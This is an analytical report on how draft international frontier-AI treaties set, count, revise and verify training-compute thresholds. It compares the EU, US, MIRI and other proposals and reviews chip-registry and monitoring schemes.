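# Setting and revising the trigger threshold in an international frontier AI licensing treaty

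## What a trigger threshold does and what it can measure

An international licensing treaty for frontier AI would require its member states to make developers get a licence before they train or release frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. National regulators or an international body might grant the licences, and the members would check on one another. No such treaty is in force. Any draft has to say which training runs or models need a licence. It does this by setting a trigger threshold, the value above which the treaty's duties apply to a training run, a model or a facility.

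Most AI work should stay below the threshold. The treaty is not meant to supervise projects such as a hospital training a program to read X-rays, and licensing them all would overwhelm its inspectors. Developers also need to know before they start training whether they need a licence, and descriptive wording does not tell them. The Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in October 2023, addresses organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems" and gives no number. Such vagueness is tolerable in voluntary guidance but not in a treaty with penalties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, suggests that a figure for training compute could make such language precise.

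### Counting training compute

A language model is in effect a very large formula whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a computer runs through trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), predicts each token from the ones before it, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This work consists of additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It differs from FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, which measures how fast a chip works. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, which is ten times 10^25.

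For a language model the usual approximation is

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic that each token requires. To make a prediction, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, another 4. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. So its training compute was roughly 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, gives the same figure. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and then only that fraction goes into the formula.)

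The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Speed here means the chip's maximum rate, and utilisation is the share of that maximum achieved in practice. An H100, a widely used NVIDIA AI chip, has a maximum speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 25,000 H100s perform about 10^19 FLOP per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

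The number format affects how much computation a chip can do in a given time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's speed with coarser 8-bit numbers as 1,979 teraFLOP per second, or about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If the developer in this example switched to 8-bit numbers and kept the same utilisation, the run would pass 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. An inspector who knew the chips and the dates but guessed the wrong format would misestimate the run's compute by a factor of two.

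The two methods use different records, one of the model's design and the other of the data centre's use, so a regulator with access to both can compare the results. Outsiders often have access to neither. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its scores on standard tests. For models whose compute was already known, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that level but could not confidently rule out. Public information alone is therefore a poor basis for enforcement, at least for models near the threshold.

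There is also no agreed standard for which operations to count. Published estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run, in which a model learns from a large body of data. They leave out test runs and the later stages, together called post-training, that teach the model to follow instructions or solve problems. The EU's AI Act counts all compute meant to improve the model before its release, including compute used to generate artificial training data. A treaty would have to choose between the narrow count, which is simpler, and the wide one, which captures more of what improves a model. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, many cheap improvements after pretraining are equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Even the wide count omits the compute a model uses once it is in service, and some techniques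 improve performance by using more compute at that stage.

### Compute, cost or capability

A treaty's trigger could measure training compute, cost or capability. A cost trigger uses either the price of a training run or the developer's revenue. A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, as determined by tests or expert judgement.

| Measure | Can a developer know it before training? | Can another state check it? | Does it track danger? |
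|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the planned size of the model and its training data. | In principle, because large runs need large data centres and leave records of chip use. | Only roughly, since some small models are dangerous and some large ones are not. |
| Cost | Approximately, from the project's budget. | With difficulty, since it would need the developer's accounts and a way to compare prices between countries. | Less well than compute, because a dollar buys more FLOP every year. |
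| Capability | No, because the tests need a model that is at least partly trained. | Only if the developer gives it access to the model. | Better than either, provided the tests find the abilities that matter. |

Compute appears in so many proposals because a developer can estimate it in advance and somebody else can verify it later, but it does not track danger closely. More training compute lowers a model's loss, the average error in its predictions, along a smooth curve. Useful and harmful abilities follow less regularly. Early models in the development of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and the ability then appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. They may be right, but the jumps would still matter to a regulator, because whether a model can give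 working instructions for a weapon is also close to all-or-nothing.

A threshold designed around large language models would also miss small specialised models such as MegaSyn, a tool that designs molecules for drug discovery. When researchers set MegaSyn to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. The compute that a given ability requires also falls as training methods improve, so a threshold that was well chosen one year may be too high the next.

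For these reasons, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a compute threshold as a filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, after which they are judged on other evidence. A hybrid trigger puts that idea into legal form by combining a compute figure, which creates a presumption that a model is covered, with a power to add or remove models on other grounds.

Developers have recently been discussing pretraining loss, a measure that lies between compute and capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare models by this measure and use it to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), a counterpart at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but pointed out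 that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and reward. The gap between loss and capability can be large. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, against 149 for o3. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks.

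### Licensing, prohibition and revision

A treaty can set a licensing threshold, above which an activity needs approval or monitoring, and a higher prohibition threshold, above which the treaty bans it. American proposals already contain versions of both. The proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would require developers of lower-compute models to register and run standard tests, and developers of higher-compute models to obtain a permit, supporting their application with a safety plan. Other proposals add a prohibition threshold with narrow exceptions, such as for a multinational safety consortium or a model with strong evidence that it is safe.

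Mistakes in setting a prohibition threshold are more serious than mistakes in setting a licensing threshold. If a licensing threshold is somewhat too low, the developers of some harmless projects have to do unnecessary paperwork. If a prohibition threshold is too low, a state gives up a technology its rivals may value and gets no benefit in return; if it is too high, the ban permits what it was meant to stop. Governments would probably accept a rough proxy much more readily for licensing than for prohibition.

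Either line can be fixed or adjustable. A fixed threshold is a number in the text of the treaty, and changing it means amending the treaty. With an adjustable threshold, the treaty gives some body the power to revise the number or ties it to a formula. The main argument for an adjustable threshold is that AI develops quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a treaty set the threshold at five times the largest existing run, so that it applied only to future models, the largest runs would reach it after one year on that trend, and it would cover more models every year after that. Meanwhile, better methods make dangerous abilities possible in runs below the threshold. The same number can therefore become too low to single out frontier models and too high to cover all the dangerous ones.

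### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The two figures that recur in this debate come from an American executive order and a European statute, neither of which sets up a licensing system. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold. It required developers to report to the government at 10^26 operations, or at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

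The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider has to test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold.

The thresholds differ tenfold because they had different purposes. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the OpenAI model that led the field in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The European threshold therefore covered the best models that already existed. The American threshold was about five times GPT-4's training compute and applied to models that nobody was yet known to have trained. Both numbers make sense mainly relative to the models of 2023, which matters when a treaty proposal borrows one of them.

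### The largest runs today

Grok 4 has the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. That is fifty times the European threshold and five times the American one. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the model in July 2025. Its predecessor, Grok 3, came out that February and used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the known record has hardly moved since early 2025, despite the fivefold yearly trend.

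A shortage of hardware does not explain this. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could do more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP in a month. A single run using the whole site at the same efficiency would pass 10^26 FLOP in about a week. Secrecy is part of the explanation, since developers rarely publish their figures and a larger run could easily be missing from the public record. Developers have also put a great deal of compute into experiments with better training methods rather than into one very large run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that assessors did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, despite the amount of data used to train it.

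On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital reported from Kaplan's post. A day later backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, added that according to an Anthropic employee the total includes post-training, and called the news really bad for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, replied that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since Anthropic said only "most", and took 3 × 10^26 as a plausible figure for one of them. That figure is a guess, as Anthropic has not published one. Even if Nesov is right, a licensing threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have left out most of the models that Anthropic, a leading developer, released in 2026.

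## Draft AI treaties and the numbers they propose

Several groups of researchers have drafted full or partial treaties that would put training compute thresholds into international law, at levels ranging from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anybody uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and would commit a coalition led by the United States and China to hold off superintelligence until it can be built safely, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such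 a treaty does not exist yet.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The draft does not regulate training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Runs above that figure need approval, so the draft's "Monitored Threshold" is a licensing threshold despite its name. Before a run starts, the government concerned must report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert body, and provide the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must then both approve the run in writing while on site. They check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if it finds something worrying.

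Above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, the draft bans training altogether. A separate and lower ban, at 10^23 FLOP, applies to post-training.

The remaining number is a hardware threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Any cluster of AI chips with more capacity than this must go, within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, into a facility that the government has declared and that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of this size to what a well-funded university lab owns. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task over a network, so owners cannot avoid the rule by spreading their chips over several machines.

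Changing these numbers would also change when the treaty permits force, which is unusual for a licensing threshold. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Article XII lets member states act against such attempts, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the hardware.

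### What counts towards the limits

The draft's definition of FLOP requires a developer to count either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If a developer performs 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers, all 10^24 count, even though each is less precise than a 16-bit operation. Each operation on 32-bit numbers presumably counts double, since the draft's measure of chip capacity scales with the length of the numbers. A developer therefore cannot lower the count by changing the number format.

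The definition of a training run is also wide. It covers any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model learns by playing against itself. It does not mention the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU's AI Act includes. More seriously, the limits apply to each run, and the definitions do not explain how to add up successive runs on the same model. Read literally, they would let a developer train a model in a hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each, none of which needs approval, and reach a total near the prohibition threshold. Inspectors might well count these as a single run, but a treaty between rivals should not leave that decision to them.

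The draft sets a separate limit on post-training because of the models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. No treaty could recall the downloaded copies, but it could stop people from improving them substantially. The draft therefore treats any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training and caps it at 10^23 FLOP. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 38 times the draft's general limit of 10^24 for a new model, and released it openly. Under the post-training cap, its users could add about 0.3% to that total in one run. Under the general limit, they could add ten times as much.

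The draft also lets the technical body authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe. A carve-out can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between the two thresholds. People may also keep using models that predate the treaty, whatever their size.

### Why the limits are below the frontier

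Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much compute goes into them. They chose to limit compute because capability tests reveal that a model is dangerous only after it exists, when somebody may steal or misuse it.

In presenting its example international AI agreement, MIRI described the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP as slightly below the compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24. That description fits a few models trained with relatively little compute, but the largest known run, for Grok 4, used five hundred times the proposed limit. MIRI's later explanation of the numbers, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, puts the limit "far lower" than the frontier and estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars.

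The main difficulty, which the same document acknowledges, is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or even an AI that can do AI research on its own. Scaling laws, the usual forecasting tool, don't help much. These formulas, fitted to small experiments, predict a larger run's loss but not what the model will be able to do, and they hold only while training methods and data stay the same. Both are improving quickly. MIRI therefore calls its prohibition threshold a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the methods and data available when the treaty starts. The licensing threshold involves a second gamble, that secret improvements made after that date will not make a run of 10^22 FLOP dangerous. In the draft, MIRI asks readers to treat many of its numbers as guesses.

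Given this uncertainty, MIRI argues for a wide margin, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. Some AI companies had also begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, so the frontier might already be close to some dangerous abilities. Another reason for caution is that a treaty takes time. MIRI imagined this one starting one to two years later, and assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. On that assumption, a run of 10^24 FLOP on the treaty's first day would produce a model as good as one that took between 3 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI wrote.

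The fog argument supports slowing down, but it does not favor 10^24 FLOP over another threshold, such as 10^23. The case for 10^24 in particular comes from experience. Dozens of models trained above that level were in use by 2025 and none had caused a catastrophe, so the level appeared safe with the methods of the time. That evidence gets weaker as methods improve. Anthropic has trained record-setting models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that the evidence may not hold for long.

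### What sixteen chips can do

The limits on training and on hardware are meant to fit together. If the largest cluster that escapes monitoring cannot finish a prohibited run in any reasonable time, inspectors need not look for smaller ones. MIRI gives the time as 730 days, without stating its assumptions. The draft rates an H100 at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so the calculation is

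16 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 730 days

The figure of 730 days assumes full utilisation, which does not happen in practice. The commentary on Article V reaches the same figure by assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, since an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about two and a half years with 8-bit numbers and five years with 16-bit numbers. The margin is therefore somewhat larger than 730 days suggests, at least for someone who uses H100s and stays within the limit of sixteen.

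The licensing threshold has no such margin. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in a week, and MIRI accepts that people could use undeclared chips to do so. It chose 16 as a compromise, because a smaller number would affect hobbyists and be harder to enforce. MIRI concedes that even clusters of 16 are probably too small to monitor reliably.

Larger clusters matter more because they could pass the prohibition threshold sooner. By the same arithmetic, a hundred H100s would take 117 days, a thousand 12 days and ten thousand little more than one day. An appendix to the draft sketches a phased registration: clusters of ten thousand or more on the first day, a thousand by day 10, a hundred by day 100, and sixteen only in the second year. Each size would come under supervision at about the time it could first complete a banned run. Article V is stricter and allows 120 days for all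 of them.

### Who may change the numbers

The draft divides the power to revise its thresholds between the Coalition Technical Body and a higher Executive Council. The technical body proposes changes through its head, the Director-General. The Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, makes its own decisions by consensus, and each member can veto any decision of the technical body.

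In an emergency, when inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General may change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research immediately, without prior approval. The change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either Council member can block approval.

The procedure for ordinary changes is less clear. Under Article III the technical body "proposes" them, which suggests that they need approval. Under Article XIV it "may change" technical definitions and methods, subject to a veto, which suggests that a change stands unless somebody objects. The commentary leans towards the second reading, since it presents the technical body's ability to decide quickly as an advantage. The council consists of two states that may not be on speaking terms, so if changes need its approval, the threshold may never move. Under the second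 reading, the technical body could still revise the threshold as the technology changes, as long as nobody objected.

Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. But the rule makes it just as hard to tighten them, and a fixed number becomes more permissive as methods improve. A state that wants looser limits could therefore get them without a vote to raise the number, by vetoing every reduction and waiting. The emergency procedure would delay this for only a month.

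The draft's main protection against this is Article VIII, which restricts research into better training methods. If that restriction worked, the thresholds would seldom need revision. To check whether it is working, the technical body may test models that developers train with compute between the two thresholds and see what a given amount of compute can achieve.

States outside the Council have almost no say. They can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment takes effect for everyone as soon as the Council's members agree on it.

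### The other drafts

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and lists compute thresholds for four: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and a paper by a group of mostly independent researchers. Some entries in the list do not match the original texts.

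The largest discrepancy concerns the last of these, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The list gives it a prohibition threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The paper describes a "pause button" for AI training in detail but does not set a threshold for pressing it. It mentions 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s only as figures that regulatory proposals often cite, and crossing them would bring closer scrutiny rather than a ban. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the listed threshold may reflect what the group had in mind. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel meet regularly and adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a given test performance with less compute than earlier models needed.

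Aguirre's entry needs a smaller correction. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as his licensing threshold. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues for closing the "gates" to superintelligence, and the example rules in its appendixes require a run of that size only to be entered in a database kept by an American agency. The trigger for advance approval is capability. A developer needs approval for a model that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence at once, where strong intelligence means matching human experts.

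The table gives the figures with these corrections. Those for *A Narrow Path* are as Koopmanschap and Barten report them.

| Draft | Licensing or registration | Prohibition | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Clusters above 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s (16 H100-equivalents) declared and monitored |
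| *A Narrow Path* | Licence above 10^25 FLOP, and for later changes that increase a model's capability | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s; ban above 10^19 |
| Keep the Future Human | Registration above 10^25 FLOP; advance approval depends on capability | 10^27 FLOP | Remote permission for clusters of 10^18 FLOP/s; ban on running a model above 10^20 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None set | None set; 10^25 FLOP cited as an example | None set; 10^20 FLOP/s cited as an example |

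About a hundred H100s running at full speed deliver 10^17 FLOP/s, and about a hundred thousand deliver 10^20. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to a model in service, which a limit on training compute would not cover. The MIRI draft has no equivalent limit because it relies on stopping dangerous models before anyone can run them.

Drafts also differ in what they count toward a FLOP threshold. Under the accounting rules in Keep the Future Human, a model's training compute includes everything that contributed to it, including data preparation, fine-tuning, and the training of any other model whose output it learned from. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP and then uses its answers to teach a second model, which takes another 2 × 10^26. Neither run exceeds the limit of 10^27, but the second model's total is at least 1.1 × 10^27, so the treaty would ban it.

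Aguirre also handles revision differently. He imagines an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would agree on the limits in discussion with member states. It could lower the cap to offset better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something like a proof of safety. The appendix has no deadlines or voting rules, so its process is hard to compare with MIRI's thirty days and two vetoes.

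### Why the numbers differ a thousandfold

The lower thresholds in the table range from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP and the prohibition thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold spread in both cases. In each draft that sets both, the two figures are a hundredfold apart, so the supervised band is about equally wide in these drafts but starts at different levels of compute.

Aguirre, in *Chapter 8* (2025), wants to prohibit superintelligence as firmly as MIRI does, so concern about superintelligence does not explain the difference. But he distinguishes between developments the world must prevent, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, and those it must manage, which include the powerful general systems that already exist. His ban therefore starts above the existing frontier. When he published the essay in early 2025, the cap was about twice the compute of Grok 3, the largest known run at the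 time. Below the cap, he relies on safety standards and strict legal liability to keep AI under control.

Scher and colleagues think that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make advanced AI safe. They therefore trust no one to manage it, and their ban has to start below the frontier. MIRI adds that the limit that matters is the one for superintelligence, and that freezing AI at its present level is not a goal in itself. It hopes that this limit is well above today's models, but it recommends staying below the frontier because it cannot say how far above.

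No publicly known run has reached 10^27 FLOP, so Aguirre's training cap, had it been in force, would probably have stopped none of the models released by the end of 2026, unless his broader way of counting caught some of them. A cap that high works only if the agency lowers it in time. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped nearly all of those models. That is its purpose, and also what most governments would find hardest to accept.

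### Lost benefits and intrusive monitoring

Critics of low limits can point to two drawbacks, both of which MIRI admits. The first is the lost value of the prohibited models. Scher and colleagues list lost AI capabilities among the drawbacks of their plan, along with losses to industry and financial markets and the end of the American lead. The second is intrusion. If a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, one of 10^22 costs roughly ten thousand. A university group in any member state planning a run of that size would have to show its code and data to an international body and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to arrive and sign. Monitoring on this scale could also expose trade secrets, and a government could use it against its own citizens.

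The first drawback is the loss of future improvements in general-purpose models. The paper replies that existing models would stay in use, chips would stay in private hands, and the exemptions would allow new systems for driving or medicine. It argues that the loss is worth accepting to avoid even a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure it takes from surveys and public estimates by experts. A limit that is too low is also easier to correct than one that is too high, because a treaty can raise the limit later but cannot undo the training of a dangerous model.

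Scher and colleagues respond to the objection about intrusion by arguing that waiting would make it worse. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the clusters that inspectors must watch will shrink at the same rate, until ordinary consumer computers become a concern. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Acting early, and restricting research so that the compute requirement stops falling, would keep the monitoring in data centres. They also argue that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people could end up in control of a superintelligence.

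Consumer hardware raises the same problem for less drastic plans. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends one such plan, Plan A, but concedes that if production of consumer chips were on course to double, the plan might need tradable production quotas or a requirement that the chips be redesigned to be useless for training AI.

How persuasive these replies are depends on whether a government accepts the premise about extinction. One that accepts the 10% figure will consider the treaty a small burden by comparison. One that thinks the risk is far smaller, or that it comes only from models well above today's frontier, has little reason to let foreign inspectors decide on ten-thousand-dollar experiments, and would probably prefer a licensing threshold nearer to 10^25. The reply about intrusion is also weaker than it looks, because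 the draft moves some of the surveillance from computers to people. To enforce the research restrictions, governments would have to keep track of the scientists who could break them, who number in the thousands or tens of thousands by the paper's estimate.

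## Checking a compute limit across borders

A licensing threshold restrains a country's developers only if other countries can tell when a developer crosses it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical check on the figures developers report. Rival states would want more evidence than those reports. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that trusted and confidential ways to verify claims about frontier AI could help contain an arms race.

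### Why rivals would choose compute

Developers make AI models out of data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are files, which are small and easy to copy. Computing power comes from chips, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) argues that controls on chips are easier to verify because chips are physical objects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) compares the ingredients of AI by how specialised they are and how much space they take up. High-end AI chips are highly specialised and take up a lot of space. Electricity use also leaves large traces, but everybody uses electricity, so a verifier who tried to account for all of it would have to investigate steelworks and hospitals too.

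The chips also come from very few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors. Treaty members could therefore count new chips at a handful of factories. A regulator can also compare the estimate in a developer's application with later records of chip use.

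MIRI divides verification into three questions: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Checking a compute limit depends mainly on the first two.

### Registering and inspecting chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, sets out an early scheme in detail. It starts with a directory of chip owners. The factory records each chip's serial number, and every later holder records the transfer, until the chip reaches the data centre that will use it. If chips go missing, the last recorded holder must account for them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.

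Chips already in use are harder to register. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips leave no formal records and that governments may keep chips in military data centres they would rather not open. An honest government has the same difficulty, because it has to convince its rivals that no large stock of untracked chips exists anywhere on its territory.

Once a directory exists, inspectors can check a random sample of the chips in it. In Shavit's design, software built into each chip saves a copy of part of the model held in the chip's memory at random moments and stores a short fingerprint of that copy. Inspectors confirm each sampled chip's serial number, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. An owner who does not want foreign inspectors in the building can send the sampled chips to a neutral site.

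The size of the sample follows from simple probability. Suppose a prohibited run used a fraction q of all the chips. The chance that s random inspections miss every one of them is (1 − q)^s, so to catch the run with probability p, inspectors need

s = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

Shavit's full formula also allows for chips that saved nothing during the period. He assumed ten million AI chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and set a goal of a 90% chance of catching a 10^25 FLOP run within 30 days. Such a run would occupy about 1,300 chips for a month, or 0.013% of the total. Catching it would take around 19,000 inspections a month, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check a thousand chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

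That is a modest bureaucracy, but it would have to grow if the threshold fell. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require ten times as many inspections. A run of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins in the MIRI draft, would occupy only one or two of these chips for a month, so inspectors would have to check nearly every chip in the world every month. Shavit's guarantee also covers only runs that use at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint saved before a run reaches the limit is not evidence of a violation. To catch smaller violations, inspectors would have to design their sampling for half the legal limit, which doubles the number of chips they check.

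### Measuring power and network traffic

An inspection reveals what a chip was doing at a few moments, while instruments in the data centre could monitor it continuously. Baker and colleagues consider sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use, and network taps, which copy a sample of the data that chips exchange. These are two of their six possible "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The other four are security features inside the chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work.

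Electricity meters are cheap and already in place, but they give only indirect evidence, because a verifier has to infer the amount of computation from the power used. A large training run draws a high and steady load, but so does a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Classifiers that combine power with network and processor data do better, and one set identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That result came from cooperative cloud data centres, and nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against an operator trying to fool them.

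Network taps reveal more about the work itself. Tapping all communication between chips would be the most thorough approach, but it would require redesigning the proprietary hardware that connects them. Taps placed further away are easier to install but pick up only part of the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device that would record a cluster's traffic in a form both sides could trust. The device is not designed to find undeclared clusters.

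All of these instruments measure from the outside, so small violations can fall within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their claims to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Three thousand H100s at 50% utilisation perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Their methods would suit a threshold near that level much better than one a thousand times lower.

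### Re-running declared work

Power and traffic data cannot establish which model a developer trained, so the developer also has to keep a transcript of the training run. The transcript includes the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals). The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random and repeats only the training between them. If the result nearly matches the later checkpoint, that part of the transcript is probably genuine. An exact match is unlikely because the hardware introduces small random differences. The verifier can then calculate the run's compute from the number of parameters and tokens in the transcript.

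No developer would hand such a transcript to a rival power. Shavit proposes checking it in a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides have examined, with no outside connection. Only the verdict would leave the cluster. He would also require every run to start from random numbers that the verifier can reproduce, so that a developer could not declare one long run as several short ones. The MIRI draft does not say how to add up successive runs. It could adopt a similar rule, but would need an exception for fine-tuning.

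The weak point is forgery. Researchers have produced fake transcripts that passed early versions of the test, and no one has yet proved that forgery is impractical for any version. Baker and colleagues list further tests that would make forgery harder, but researchers have done only limited experiments with them. One of the stronger tests, which requires the developer to use the training data in a verifiably random order, does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it trains. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Verifiers do have one advantage, because the developer must commit to a transcript before knowing which tests they will run. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its detection methods secret for similar reasons.

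Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. That effort would include installing special-purpose hardware and building a data centre that both sides had verified. Their assumptions were pessimistic, including that algorithms improve rapidly. Ansari is less encouraging about timing, because the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature, and the concentration of chip manufacturing that makes them practical may not last.

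### Whether anyone can confirm the total

Even with access to a facility, inspectors must partly infer the number of FLOP in a declared run. Baker and colleagues concede that there is no simple way to deduce how fast a chip is computing. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task and the software.

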